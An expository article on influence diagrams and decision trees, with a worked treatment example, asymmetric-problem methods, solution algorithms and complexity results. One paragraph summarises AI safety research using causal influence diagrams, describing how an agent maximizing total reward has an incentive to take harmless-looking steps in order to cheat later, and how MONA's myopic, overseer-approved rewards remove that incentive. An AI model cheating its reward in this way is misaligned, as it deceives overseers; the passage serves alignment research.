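"Minimal" means the condition would fail if anything were left out of C. In Heckerman and Shachter's example, a physician recommends a drug or advises against it, the patient takes it or doesn't, and he recovers or doesn't. The physician believes her advice can affect recovery only by changing whether the patient takes the drug. Taking the drug is then a cause of recovery with respect to her advice.

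Because of the words "with respect to", a decision maker can ignore causal questions that make no difference to her. When the physician in the running example chooses a treatment, she can no longer change whether the patient had D, P or S when he walked in. None of these responds to T, so she does not need to know whether D causes P, and reversing the arrow between them would not change the expected utilities of the four policies. If she could prescribe the drug that prevents P, she would need to know whether D causes P.

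A drawback of this definition is that whether something counts as a cause depends on the available choices. A gene that nobody can alter is not a cause of anything, but becomes one when gene therapy arrives. Heckerman and Shachter answer that people can imagine a decision to alter the gene, even if it is not practicable. This allows people to keep speaking of genetic causes, but to imagine the decision properly, they have to say what else it would change, which already takes much causal knowledge. The definition is more convincing as a way of questioning an expert than as an account of what causation is.

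### Canonical form

An ordinary influence diagram can leave out important facts about causes. Suppose half of patients recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they don't. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure half of the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. The probability table for recovery is the same in both cases.

Heckerman and Shachter distinguish the cases by putting the diagram into canonical form, in which every chance node that responds to a decision is downstream of one, and every chance node downstream of a decision is deterministic. This moves all the uncertainty into nodes that the decisions cannot affect. In the drug example, the new node is the patient's type, which is "helped", "hurt", "always cured" or "never cured". His type and whether he takes the drug then determine whether he recovers. If the drug does nothing, every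 patient is "always cured" or "never cured". If it cures half and harms half, every patient is "helped" or "hurt", and a test that told them apart would be very valuable.

Canonical form usually needs more probabilities, because a quantity with b values whose cause has a values can have up to bᵃ types. It can still need fewer than the closest alternative, Pearl's causal theory, which requires a causal explanation for every dependence. Suppose a gene affects how patients respond to advice and how they respond to the drug. In canonical form, the gene only changes how common each type is, and the model needs 13 probabilities. In Pearl's theory, the gene is itself a cause, so each type has to specify a response to every combination of gene and advice, or of gene and drug, and the model needs 31 probabilities.

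AI safety researchers use causal influence diagrams, in which the arrows stand for causal dependence, to study what an AI agent has reason to do. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues showed how to read some of an agent's incentives from the graph alone. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a quantity if it can gain utility by influencing it. As *MONA* (2025) restates their result, a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the quantity to a utility node. An agent trained in the ordinary way to maximize its total reward has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, so it may take a harmless-looking step now to cheat later. *MONA* proposes rewarding each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, which removes the paths through later states. *The Impossibility of Eliciting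 Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same diagrams to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls Everitt's analysis descriptive because it starts from a given causal graph, and proposes instead to build incentives into an agent and measure whether its behavior changes.

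## Influence diagrams and decision trees

A decision tree for the physician's problem branches first on the symptom S, then on the treatment decision T, and finally on the pathological state P and the disease D, which she never observes. These four yes-or-no branchings make 16 paths, which decision analysts call scenarios, and each scenario ends in a utility. The path on which the patient has the symptom, gets the treatment and has both P and D ends in a utility of 10.

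Shenoy lists simplicity as one strength of decision trees, since each path describes a possible course of events for one patient and is easy to follow. But even this small tree contains probabilities that the physician did not supply.

### Turning the probabilities round

Every branch for an event carries a probability given everything earlier on its path. The tree therefore uses Pr(S), Pr(P | S) and Pr(D | P, S), whereas the physician gave Pr(D), Pr(P | D) and Pr(S | P). Before finishing the tree, an analyst has to convert her numbers with Bayes' theorem, a step that decision analysts call preprocessing. Shenoy starts from nature's tree, which runs from D to P to S, and multiplies the probabilities along its eight paths:

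| | D and P both present | P present, D absent | D present, P absent | D and P both absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 0.0560 | 0.0945 | 0.0040 | 0.1530 |
| No symptom | 0.0240 | 0.0405 | 0.0160 | 0.6120 |

The top row adds up to 0.3075, the share of patients with the symptom. Among them, (0.0560 + 0.0945) / 0.3075, or 48.9%, have P. The same calculation for the bottom row shows that 9.3% of patients without the symptom have P. If a patient has P, the probability of D is 37.2% both with the symptom (0.0560 / 0.1505) and without it (0.0240 / 0.0645).

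A missing arrow in the diagram represents this conditional independence. In the tree, it appears only as the same probability repeated in several places, and a reader can't tell whether the repetition reflects a fact about the disease or is a coincidence.

The analyst can avoid preprocessing with a method that Bielza and Shenoy, in *A Comparison of Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems* (1999), trace to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on games. The analyst draws the tree in the order D, P, S, T and can then enter the physician's own probabilities directly. This tree has eight treatment nodes, four of them for patients with the symptom, and the physician can't tell those four apart. The analyst groups them into an "information set", and the physician must make the same choice at every node in it. This makes the drawing more complicated, and nobody can determine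 the best choice at one node without considering the others in its set.

### Averaging out and folding back

Once the probabilities are converted, the analyst solves the tree by working backwards from its endpoints. At each chance node, he replaces the branches with their average utility, weighted by probability. At each decision node, he keeps only the branch with the highest utility. Howard Raiffa, who wrote the standard early textbook on decision analysis, called this "averaging out and folding back".

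The last branching in each scenario is D. If the physician treats a patient who has P, the average over D is 0.372 × 10 + 0.628 × 6 = 7.488. The other averages follow in the same way:

| | P present | P absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 7.488 | 4.102 |
| Do not treat | 1.256 | 9.771 |

The next step averages over P. For a patient with the symptom, treating has an expected utility of 0.489 × 7.488 + 0.511 × 4.102 = 5.759, and not treating has 5.603. For a patient without the symptom, treating has 4.417 and not treating has 8.978. So the physician should treat only if the symptom is present. The expected utility of this policy is 0.3075 × 5.759 + 0.6925 × 8.978 = 7.988, the same value she found by comparing whole policies.

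Folding back is much quicker than comparing policies because it settles each treatment node separately. Five yes-or-no symptoms would allow more than four billion policies, but the tree would have only 32 treatment nodes, each requiring one comparison.

Each of the four averages over D was used twice, once for patients with the symptom and once for those without. The full tree has eight D nodes, but only four are distinct. Coalescence, the technique SRI's analysts were pursuing in 1974, means drawing or calculating each distinct node only once.

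Coalescence depends on the order of the branches. The physician never observes P or D, so she could put D before P without changing the answer. But with that order, nothing would merge, because the subtrees for P would differ: if a patient has the disease, the probability of P is 93% with the symptom and 60% without it. The analyst must choose an order with little to guide him. Automating coalescence is also awkward, according to Bielza and Shenoy, because a program must build the whole tree before it can look for repeated parts.

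The whole tree soon becomes too large to build, because each extra yes-or-no quantity doubles the number of scenarios, and 50 such quantities make more than a quadrillion. In an influence diagram, each extra quantity adds one node and its arrows. If the physician learned of a second symptom of P, she would add an oval, two arrows and two probabilities to the diagram. The tree would grow to 32 scenarios, and she would have to recalculate the probability of P for every combination of symptoms.

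A small influence diagram can still represent a large problem. Each yes-or-no parent doubles the size of a chance node's table. Under no-forgetting, the policy for the last decision also needs an entry for every combination of earlier observations and choices, which can be too many for a computer to store.

### From diagram to tree

Howard and Matheson expected analysts to solve a diagram by converting it into a tree, so they needed to know when the conversion was possible. They called a diagram with one decision maker and no-forgetting a "decision network". A "decision-tree network" is a decision network in which the decision maker, before making each decision, has observed every chance node upstream of it. An analyst can convert such a diagram directly into a tree because the observed chance nodes can go before each decision and the rest after it, and every probability already has the form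 the tree needs.

The physician's diagram does not meet this condition, since D and P are both upstream of T and she sees neither. *Influence Diagrams, their Evaluation and their Applications* (Witte, Lucchese and Vinkhuijzen, 2015) describes the obstacle as an unobserved quantity that influences one thing before a decision and another after it. Its example, from Howard and Matheson, is a regulator's choice to ban, restrict or permit a chemical that may cause cancer. If the regulator chooses without any evidence, the diagram converts directly to a decision tree. If she first sees the result of an imperfect laboratory test, the chemical's true effect is upstream of her choice, and converting the diagram requires reversing an arrow.

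Arc reversal uses Bayes' theorem to reverse an arrow between two chance nodes, and each node inherits the other's parents. The physician can reverse D → P and then P → S to get the chain S → P → D, which is a decision-tree network and yields the tree above. If she reversed P → S first, S would inherit D as a parent. She would then have to reverse D → S too, and P would have both S and D as parents. The resulting tree is correct, but it puts D before P and so loses the coalescence.

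A converted tree need not include everything in the diagram. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams*, a 1994 paper (Qi, Zhang and Poole, 2013), describes a tree that branches only on what the decision maker sees and does. A Bayesian network algorithm calculates the probabilities on the branches and the expected utilities at the ends. The physician's tree would then have four endpoints instead of sixteen, with the values 5.759, 5.603, 4.417 and 8.978, and she would only have to pick the better value in each pair.

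### Tests that nobody ordered

Trees do better when what can happen depends on earlier choices. Suppose the physician sees the symptom, decides whether to order a laboratory test for P, sees the result if there is one, and then decides about treatment. In a tree, the "no test" branch goes straight to the treatment decision. An influence diagram always includes a node R for the result, and R must have a value even if she doesn't order the test. The usual remedy is to add a dummy state, an artificial value meaning "no result", such as "not available" in Shachter's encephalitis diagram.

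Let a be the probability of a positive result in a patient with P, and b the probability in a patient without it. The table for R is then:

| | No test, P present | No test, P absent | Test, P present | Test, P absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 0 | a | b |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 1 − a | 1 − b |
| No result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The diagram uses twelve entries to record two numbers. The tree has 48 scenarios, 16 without the test and 32 with it. The diagram's nodes have 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations of values, half of them impossible. A standard solution method would find the best treatment for 12 combinations of symptom, test decision and result, including six that can't occur, such as a positive result when no test was ordered.

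A problem like this is asymmetric, which in Shenoy's definition means that its tree has fewer scenarios than there are combinations of values. Bielza and colleagues distinguish three sources of asymmetry. An event may exist only on some paths, as with the test result. The order of events may vary, since the result comes before treatment on some paths and is absent from others. An alternative may be unavailable after certain events.

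Their example of a missing alternative is an electric utility that can build a conventional nuclear reactor, an advanced one or none. The conventional reactor earns $8 billion if it works and has a 2% chance of failing, which would lose $4 billion. The advanced one earns $12 billion if it works, but has a 24.4% chance of a limited accident that would lose $6 billion and a 9.6% chance of a major one that would lose $10 billion. For $1 billion, the utility can first test the advanced reactor's components. If the result is bad, the regulator will not license the advanced design.

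The tree has 21 scenarios. Folding it back shows that the best plan is to do the test, then build the advanced reactor if the result is excellent and the conventional one otherwise, for an expected profit of $8.13 billion. The ordinary diagram has 144 combinations of values. It also needs a second workaround, because its building decision always offers all three alternatives. The analyst has to draw an arrow from the test result to a value node and enter an enormous loss for building the advanced reactor after a bad result, so that the solution never includes that choice.

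A dummy state causes more trouble if its node is a parent of other chance nodes. The modeler must then invent probabilities for those nodes given "no result", and these must agree with the original joint distribution.

Qi and colleagues measured the unnecessary computation on an older example, in which a man is deciding whether to buy a used car. He can test the steering, the fuel and electrical systems together, or the transmission, and he can test the differential only after testing the transmission. When he decides whether to buy, he can be in any of 12 information states, each a combination of tests and results, but a solver using an ordinary influence diagram considers 96. Qi and colleagues gave each decision node a function that lists the alternatives available in each information state, and their conversion to a decision tree drops every state with zero probability. Their method found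 the best purchase decision for only the 12 possible states.

Some possible states also don't need to be considered separately. For example, if refusing the car were the best choice after any bad transmission test, there would be no need to consider each result for the differential. In *Exploiting the Rule Structure for Decision Making within the Independent Choice Logic*, a paper from the 1990s, Poole (2013) replaces the tables with logical rules, which can express that one quantity matters only for certain values of another. His method then distinguishes between observations only where the difference could affect utility. In principle, a program could combine this with the removal of impossible states.

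### Repairing the diagram

Several researchers tried to give influence diagrams the flexibility of decision trees without the trees' growth in size. In 1993, James Smith, Samuel Holtzman and James Matheson kept the graph but replaced the tables inside its nodes with small "distribution trees". In the reactor problem, the distribution tree for the test result has a single branch for "no test", which leads to "no result" whatever the condition of the reactor. The tree for the building decision has two alternatives after a bad result and three otherwise, so the diagram doesn't need an imaginary loss.

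But this method keeps the dummy state and records the same fact in several places. For instance, both the result node and the building node specify that no test means no result. Bielza and Shenoy, who solved the reactor problem with four different techniques, worried that an analyst might enter contradictory information in different nodes. They also found that the method still involves unnecessary calculation. When it averages over the advanced reactor's possible accidents, it includes the case of building that reactor after a bad result, because it has not yet reached the node containing the rule against doing so.

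Shenoy's valuation networks put such rules in nodes of their own. One node lists the 11 permitted combinations (out of 24) of test decision, test result and building decision, and the solution method uses the list throughout. A valuation network also accepts any factors that multiply to the joint distribution, so they don't have to be conditional probabilities. This makes the method more general, but it is harder to ask an expert for a number that isn't the probability of anything in particular. The extra nodes clutter the drawing, and the 1999 method could not express that the safety of a conventional reactor is irrelevant if nobody builds one.

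Zvi Covaliu and Robert Oliver's sequential decision diagrams (1995) come closest to a tree. Each quantity appears once, and an arrow means "comes next", sometimes with a condition such as "if the test is done". Six paths through the graph represent all 21 scenarios of the reactor problem, with no dummy states, and coalescence happens automatically. But the graph doesn't show what depends on what, so the analyst also needs an influence diagram. The analyst must reverse arrows in it until the two graphs have compatible orders, then copy the contents of both into a large table. The test result has four possible values in one graph and three in the other.

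Bielza and Shenoy concluded that no technique was best in all respects and suggested decision trees for small problems. They noted that no software existed for any of the three newer techniques in the form they had compared.

Later methods mostly combined earlier ones. Riza Demirer and Shenoy merged sequential decision diagrams with valuation networks, which removed the dummy states and the duplicate graph. *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2013), a paper from 2000, puts most of the asymmetry into the graph, where a reader can see it. Its algorithm splits the problem into a tree of symmetric subproblems and solves each one by existing methods. This compromise is appealing because the algorithm branches only where the asymmetry requires it.

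Other researchers moved further from the influence diagram. *A New Method for tackling Asymmetric Decision Problems* (2015) uses chain event graphs, which can be solved without arc reversal, for problems such as treating a patient whose body may reject the treatment. *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities* (2016) argues that many graphical extensions lose the simplicity that made influence diagrams attractive, and writes expected utility as polynomials instead. Asymmetry then makes the problem easier because impossible combinations drop out of the formula, but a client has to read algebra instead of a picture.

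### Tests in any order

These repairs are of limited help when the decision maker can also choose the order of her decisions. Suppose a doctor who suspects diabetes can order a blood test, a cheaper urine test, both in either order, or neither. An ordinary diagram requires a fixed sequence, so the analyst must create artificial decisions called "first test" and "second test". Each has three alternatives (blood, urine or none), and each result node has five values because it must cover both kinds of test and the case where no test is done.

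This becomes unwieldy with more tests. According to Díez, Luque and colleagues (2014), in *Decision analysis networks*, a diagram for n tests needs n such decisions with n + 1 alternatives each, and n(n − 1)/2 dummy value nodes to prevent repeated tests and other impossible sequences. Ten tests therefore need 45 value nodes that don't represent anyone's preferences. Adding an eleventh test takes almost as much effort as rebuilding the diagram from scratch.

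*Unconstrained influence diagrams*, a 2002 paper (Jensen and Vomlelová, 2013), dropped the requirement that a single path run through all the decisions. For example, a blood test and a urine test can each have a decision node, with no path between them, and both come before treatment. A result becomes available once the doctor has made every decision upstream of it. The solution has to include a rule for what to do next as well as a policy for each decision. In one possible solution, the doctor could order the urine test first, then the blood test only if the urine test is positive.

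To find this rule, the algorithm builds a graph of the orders worth considering. It can leave out many orders because making a free observation sooner never hurts, and because swapping two neighboring decisions makes no difference if nothing is learned between them. Jensen and Vomlelová's example is a king who must set his daughter's suitor three tasks before allowing a marriage. The king may also start a war or retire, but he can't start a war after retiring. Their program solved this in 30 seconds. With nine decisions and no restrictions on their order, it took eight minutes, and with ten it ran out of memory.

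A shortcut that improves one policy at a time until no single change helps can miss the best plan, as Bielza and colleagues show with the diabetes problem. If neither test is worth its cost alone, a program that starts with no tests will not add one, even though the best plan may be a urine test followed by a blood test for patients who test positive.

Unconstrained diagrams still need dummy states, because a result node must have a value even if the doctor decides against the test. Sequential influence diagrams, which Finn Jensen, Thomas Nielsen and Shenoy introduced in 2006, need no dummy states and leave the order of the tests open. Bielza and colleagues considered them the most efficient representation of the diabetes problem. Díez and colleagues disagree. They think such a diagram is hard to build and to explain to experts because it consists of two overlapping graphs, one for dependence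 and one for sequence.

Their own proposal, the decision analysis network, replaces information arrows with two kinds of label. A restriction rules out combinations of values, so a restriction on the arrow from "order the test" to "result" can rule out a result without a test. A revelation label specifies which choice makes a quantity known. In the physician's problem, R would need only the values "positive" and "negative". Its table would still have columns for patients who don't have the test, but these would contain only zeros. When no decision has to come first, converting the network to a tree adds a decision about which one to make next.

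Díez and colleagues compare the main proposals as follows:

| | Needs dummy states | Needs a fixed order of decisions | Needs information arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence diagram | yes | yes | yes |
| Diagram with distribution trees | no | yes | yes |
| Asymmetric influence diagram | no | yes | yes |
| Sequential valuation network | no | yes | yes |
| Unconstrained influence diagram | yes | no | no |
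| Sequential influence diagram | no | no | yes |
| Decision analysis network | no | no | no |

The inventors of one of the methods drew up this table, so it is not surprising that their method does best. The "no" for distribution trees is also questionable, since Bielza and Shenoy's version of the reactor problem still has a "no result" state. The practical evidence is more persuasive. Díez and colleagues developed their networks while working on a real problem, which was to find out how far a lung cancer has spread when six tests are available. A later network dealt with when to implant an artificial knee. They reported that nobody had used a rival method for asymmetric problems in a real application. They also looked through 23 books that describe decision trees and found no example that their networks couldn't represent.

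Their algorithms solved problems with up to 12 tests. Twelve tests can be done in about 480 million different orders, and there are far more possible plans, because the choice of the next test may depend on the results so far. In the journal version, also called *Decision analysis networks*, Bermejo, Díez Vegas and Luque Gallego (2018) argue that nearly all real problems are asymmetric and that their networks might therefore replace influence diagrams as the standard tool. Every influence diagram has an equivalent network of this kind, and the same algorithms solve both, so an analyst would lose little by switching. Analysts can build and solve the networks in OpenMarkov, which is free.

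### Several decision makers

Decision trees descend from the game trees of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which several players take turns. A decision tree is in effect a game against nature. Game trees can grow exponentially with the number of players, so Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to games. In their multi-agent influence diagrams, each decision node and each value node belongs to a particular player, who tries to maximize the sum of their own value nodes. Witte and colleagues use four nodes to draw the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to betray the other. Each suspect has a decision node and a value node. Both decisions have arrows to both value nodes, but no arrow connects the decisions because neither suspect knows what the other will do. There may be no strategy that is best for everyone, so the usual solution is a Nash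 equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, point out that the missing arrows often allow a large game to be split into smaller ones, which can make finding an equilibrium exponentially faster. A game can have many equilibria, so they also develop ways to discard the less rational ones. This difficulty disappears when there is only one player, because the multi-agent diagram is then an ordinary influence diagram, as *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) notes.

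## How a diagram is solved

Analysts drew influence diagrams for about ten years before anyone could solve one without first converting it into a tree. Scott Olmsted described a direct method in his 1983 Stanford dissertation, and *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 1986) presented a direct algorithm for any well-formed diagram. The algorithm removes the nodes one at a time, without changing the expected utility of the best strategy, until only the value node is left. That node then holds the highest expected utility the decision maker can achieve. Along the way, the algorithm records the best policy for each decision.

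### The four operations

The simplest operation deletes a barren node, which is a chance or decision node with no children. If the physician's diagram included a second symptom that she never looks at, that symptom would be barren. A barren chance node can be deleted because its probabilities add up to 1 whatever its parents' values are, so it drops out of the formula for expected utility. A barren decision can be deleted because every alternative is equally good. Deleting a barren node may leave its parents without children, and then they can be deleted too.

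The second operation averages out a chance node X, and requires that the value node be X's only child. If a stands for the values of X's parents and b for the values of the value node's other parents, the new utility function is

u_new(a, b) = Σₓ Pr(x | a) × u(x, b)

The value node inherits X's parents.

The third operation maximizes out a decision node D. The value node must be D's only child, and all the value node's other parents must also be parents of D:

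u_new(b) = max over d of u(d, b)

The policy for the decision is the alternative that gives the maximum for each b. The condition about parents ensures that the decision maker will know b when she chooses. If the physician maximized out T at the start, she would get the best treatment for each combination of D and P, which she couldn't use because she can't see either.

A chance node often has other chance nodes as children, and the fourth operation, arc reversal, deals with these. Take an arrow from X to Y. Let a be the values of the parents that only X has, c the values of the parents that only Y has (apart from X), and b the values of the parents they share. Then

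Pr(y | a, b, c) = Σₓ Pr(y | x, b, c) × Pr(x | a, b)

Pr(x | y, a, b, c) = Pr(y | x, b, c) × Pr(x | a, b) / Pr(y | a, b, c)

An arrow from X to Y can be reversed only if there is no other directed path from X to Y, because the reversed arrow would form a cycle with such a path. After the reversal, each node has inherited the other's parents.

One of these operations is always available. Shachter proved this for chance nodes. Since the diagram has no cycles, at least one of a chance node's children is not downstream of any other. The direct arrow is then the only path from the node to that child, so the analyst can reverse it and move on to the next child.

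For a diagram with decisions, the argument also depends on no-forgetting and a fixed order of decisions. Suppose a chance node is a parent of the value node, and the decision maker doesn't know its outcome at her last decision. Under no-forgetting, she didn't know it at any earlier decision either, so none of the chance node's children is a decision. The analyst can reverse its arrows to other chance nodes and average it out. Once no such parents remain, the decision maker knows everything that still affects utility, and the analyst can delete any barren nodes and maximize out the last decision. The same argument then applies to the decision before it.

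### Solving the physician's problem

The physician sees S before choosing T, but never sees D or P. Solving the diagram therefore requires removing D and P before T, and T before S. Shenoy removes them in the order D, P, T, S.

D has two children, P and U, so the first step is to reverse the arrow from D to P:

| | Probability | D present, given this | D absent, given this |
|---|---|---|---|
| P present | 0.215 | 0.372 | 0.628 |
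| P absent | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

The value node is now D's only child. Averaging out D leaves a utility function of T and P:

| | P present | P absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 7.488 | 4.102 |
| Do not treat | 1.256 | 9.771 |

P still has an arrow to S, and reversing it gives:

| | Probability | P present, given this | P absent, given this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 0.3075 | 0.489 | 0.511 |
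| No symptom | 0.6925 | 0.093 | 0.907 |

The next step averages out P. The value node inherits P's new parent, S:

| | Symptom | No symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 5.759 | 4.417 |
| Do not treat | 5.603 | 8.978 |

The value node's parents are now T and S, and S is a parent of T, so for the first time the condition for maximizing out T holds. The larger number in each column becomes the new utility:

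| | Utility | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 5.759 | treat |
| No symptom | 8.978 | do not treat |

Finally, averaging out S gives 7.988. These are the same numbers that folding back the tree produced.

### Counting the arithmetic

Shenoy counted every addition, multiplication, division and comparison in the two methods:

| | Diagram | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the probabilities | 20 | 30 |
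| Averaging and maximizing | 29 | 29 |
| Total | 49 | 59 |

Solving the diagram takes ten fewer operations than solving the tree because each arc reversal involves only two chance nodes, while the tree method first calculates the joint distribution of all three.

The saving depends on the order of removal. If the physician removed P before D, reversing P → S would make D a parent of S, and averaging out P would leave a utility function of three quantities instead of two. By the same count, this order takes 71 operations, more than the tree does.

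Eight of the 49 operations are divisions, and Shenoy points out that a later multiplication cancels each of them. They are there only because an influence diagram must hold proper conditional probabilities after every step. Without that requirement, the physician could calculate

Σ_S max_T Σ_P Pr(S | P) × Σ_D Pr(D) × Pr(P | D) × u(T, D, P)

from the inside out, which takes 31 operations. Just before she maximizes, she has this table:

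| | Symptom | No symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1.771 | 3.059 |
| Do not treat | 1.723 | 6.217 |

Each column is the corresponding column of expected utilities multiplied by the share of patients it applies to. Multiplying a whole column by the same number doesn't change which entry is larger, so the policy is the same. The total is again 1.771 + 6.217 = 7.988.

Shenoy's valuation networks avoid the divisions in this way. *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making* (Shachter and Ndilikilikesha, 2013) does the same but keeps the directed graph, allowing any nonnegative tables whose product is the joint distribution. This speeds up the calculation only by a constant factor, and the arrows lose their usual meaning because some of the information about a quantity may be stored in the tables of its descendants. The paper therefore shows how to convert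 the result back into an ordinary diagram.

### Why some diagrams are hard

Large diagrams are slow to solve mainly because nodes inherit parents. Suppose a disease has ten yes-or-no symptoms, all of which the physician will see, and the symptoms are independent given the disease. The probability tables for the disease and its symptoms need 21 numbers in total. If the physician removes the disease first, the second symptom inherits the first as a parent, the third inherits the first two, and so on up to the tenth, which has nine parents. The tables then need 1,023 numbers.

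A standard measure of this difficulty is treewidth. To find it, one arranges the chance and decision nodes in a tree of overlapping clusters. Each of these nodes must share a cluster with all its parents, the parents of each value node must appear together in some cluster, and the clusters that contain any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster, in the arrangement that keeps that size as small as possible. The physician's diagram needs two clusters, {D, P, T} and {P, T, S}, so its treewidth is 2. The time to calculate the expected utility of one given strategy grows exponentially with treewidth, but a diagram can have thousands of nodes and still have a small treewidth.

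Remembered history causes a second kind of growth. Suppose a doctor sees a patient ten times, and each time observes one yes-or-no symptom and makes one yes-or-no choice. Under no-forgetting, her last policy must specify a choice for every combination of ten symptoms and nine earlier choices, 524,288 in all. Any algorithm that writes out this table needs at least that many steps. The 19 remembered variables are also parents of the last decision, so they must share a cluster with it, and the treewidth is at least 19.

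Some remembered information is irrelevant. For instance, if a perfect test told the physician whether the patient had P, the symptom could not affect her choice of treatment. A program can use the d-separation test to find many such cases from the graph and delete the information arrows before solving the diagram. In an example in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013), this helped reduce the largest cluster from six variables to four. If each variable had two values, the largest table would shrink from 64 entries to 16.

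### Faster exact methods

The first major extension of Shachter's algorithm allowed diagrams to have several value nodes. In 1990, Joseph Tatman and Shachter added an operation that merges two value nodes by adding their utility functions. Hansen, Shi and Khaled, in *A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation*, advise delaying these mergers as long as possible, because a merged node can need a much larger table. For example, six value nodes that each depend on a separate pair of yes-or-no quantities have 24 entries in total, but a single merged node would have 4,096.

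*From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, a 1994 paper (Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, 2013), presents a method that arranges the clusters in a junction tree, which respects the order in which the decision maker learns things. The algorithm then passes tables from cluster to cluster toward a root. In the physician's problem, the cluster {D, P, T} would send {P, T, S} the probabilities of P and the four averages over D (7.488, 4.102, 1.256 and 9.771). The algorithm can then find the best treatment in the second cluster without referring to D again.

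All these methods work through every entry in a table, even if many are zero or equal. This wastes computation in asymmetric problems, where many combinations are impossible. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits*, write out the calculation as a circuit, a network of additions, multiplications and maximizations much like the nested formula above. A compiler can simplify the circuit before use. One sweep up the circuit finds the best strategy and its expected utility, and one sweep down finds how the result would change with each number in the diagram. Compiling may take a long time, but the analyst can then reuse the circuit with new evidence.

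Hansen and colleagues address the growth of policies by borrowing from partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). These model repeated decisions about something that changes over time and the decision maker observes only imperfectly, such as a machine's condition. A policy in a POMDP can depend on the decision maker's current probabilities instead of her whole history.

If the physician gives P a probability of p, treating has an expected utility of 7.488p + 4.102(1 − p), and not treating has 1.256p + 9.771(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 47.6%, so she should treat whenever P is more probable than that. When the patient has the symptom, the probability of P is 48.9%, just above this threshold. If she could see ten symptoms of P, a table for her policy would have 1,024 rows, but the threshold would still be 47.6%.

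With more stages, the expected utility of each possible plan for the remaining decisions is linear in the current probabilities, as in these two formulas. Hansen and colleagues work backwards from the last stage and discard any plan that is never the best, whatever the probabilities. The number of plans can still grow very quickly, but they can often discard most of them early.

### Decisions with limited memory

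Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped the no-forgetting assumption in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). In their limited-memory influence diagrams, the decision maker knows only the quantities that have an arrow into the current decision. If the doctor with ten appointments uses only the latest symptom, each of her policies has two rows, but she may lose some expected utility by ignoring the rest. Another reason to drop the assumption, which Zhang gave earlier in *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks* (1994), is that several people may share a goal but be unable to tell each other what they know.

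The standard method for these diagrams is single policy updating. It starts with any strategy and updates the policy for one decision at a time. At each step, it treats the other decisions as chance nodes that follow their current policies and finds the best policy for the decision being updated. Expected utility never falls, and the method stops when no change to a single policy would raise it.

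As with the diabetes tests, the resulting strategy may not be the best one. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, describe a game in which players in separate rooms each choose to add a ball to an urn or remove one. Nobody knows what is in the urn or what the others chose. If a player tries to remove a ball from an empty urn, two balls go in instead. If a player tries to add a ball when there are already two, nothing happens. The team scores 1 if the urn is empty at the end and 0 otherwise. With two players and an urn that starts empty, there are four strategies:

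| First player | Second player | Balls after each turn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Remove | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Add | Add | 1, 2 | 0 |
| Remove | Remove | 2, 1 | 0 |
| Remove | Add | 2, 2 | 0 |

If single policy updating starts from the last row, it stops there, because the score stays at 0 when only one player changes. Both players add if only the first changes, and both remove if only the second does. They would score 1 if both changed at once. From any of the other three rows, the method would find the best strategy.

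If the second player knew the first player's choice, this could not happen. The program would first find that the second player should remove a ball if the first player added one, and then that the first player should add one. Zhang identified the weakest condition on the graph that guarantees a program can solve the decisions one at a time like this. All diagrams with no-forgetting meet this condition, as do some without.

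Users of decision software can run into this problem without noticing. The default algorithm in the commercial program Hugin stops when no change to a single policy helps, so it can miss the best strategy in some limited-memory diagrams, according to *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). GeNIe, another widely used program, assumes no-forgetting. In *Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information*, Nilsson and Höhle (2005) proposed alternatives to single policy updating, including one that always makes the most valuable single change and one based on simulated annealing, a form of random search.

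### How hard is it in theory?

Limited-memory diagrams have small policies but can be very hard to solve. Mauá and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any strategy has an expected utility above a given number. This holds even if the diagram has treewidth 2, no variable has more than three values, and no two nodes are connected by more than one path (ignoring the arrows' directions). The urn game belongs to this class. It is easy to calculate the expected utility of one strategy in such a diagram, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of strategies.

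Even finding a strategy close to the best one can be intractable. Let θ be the number of probabilities and utilities needed to specify the diagram. If variables can have any number of values, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a strategy whose expected utility is within any factor smaller than 2^θ of the best, unless P = NP. When θ is 20, 2^θ is about a million. The result holds even for diagrams of bounded treewidth with at most one path between any two nodes.

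A near-optimal strategy is easier to find if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) gives an algorithm for this case that finds a strategy within a factor of 1 + ε of the best, for any ε between 0 and 1. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the diagram and in 1/ε.

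These hardness results depend only on the assumption that P and NP differ, which is still an open question.

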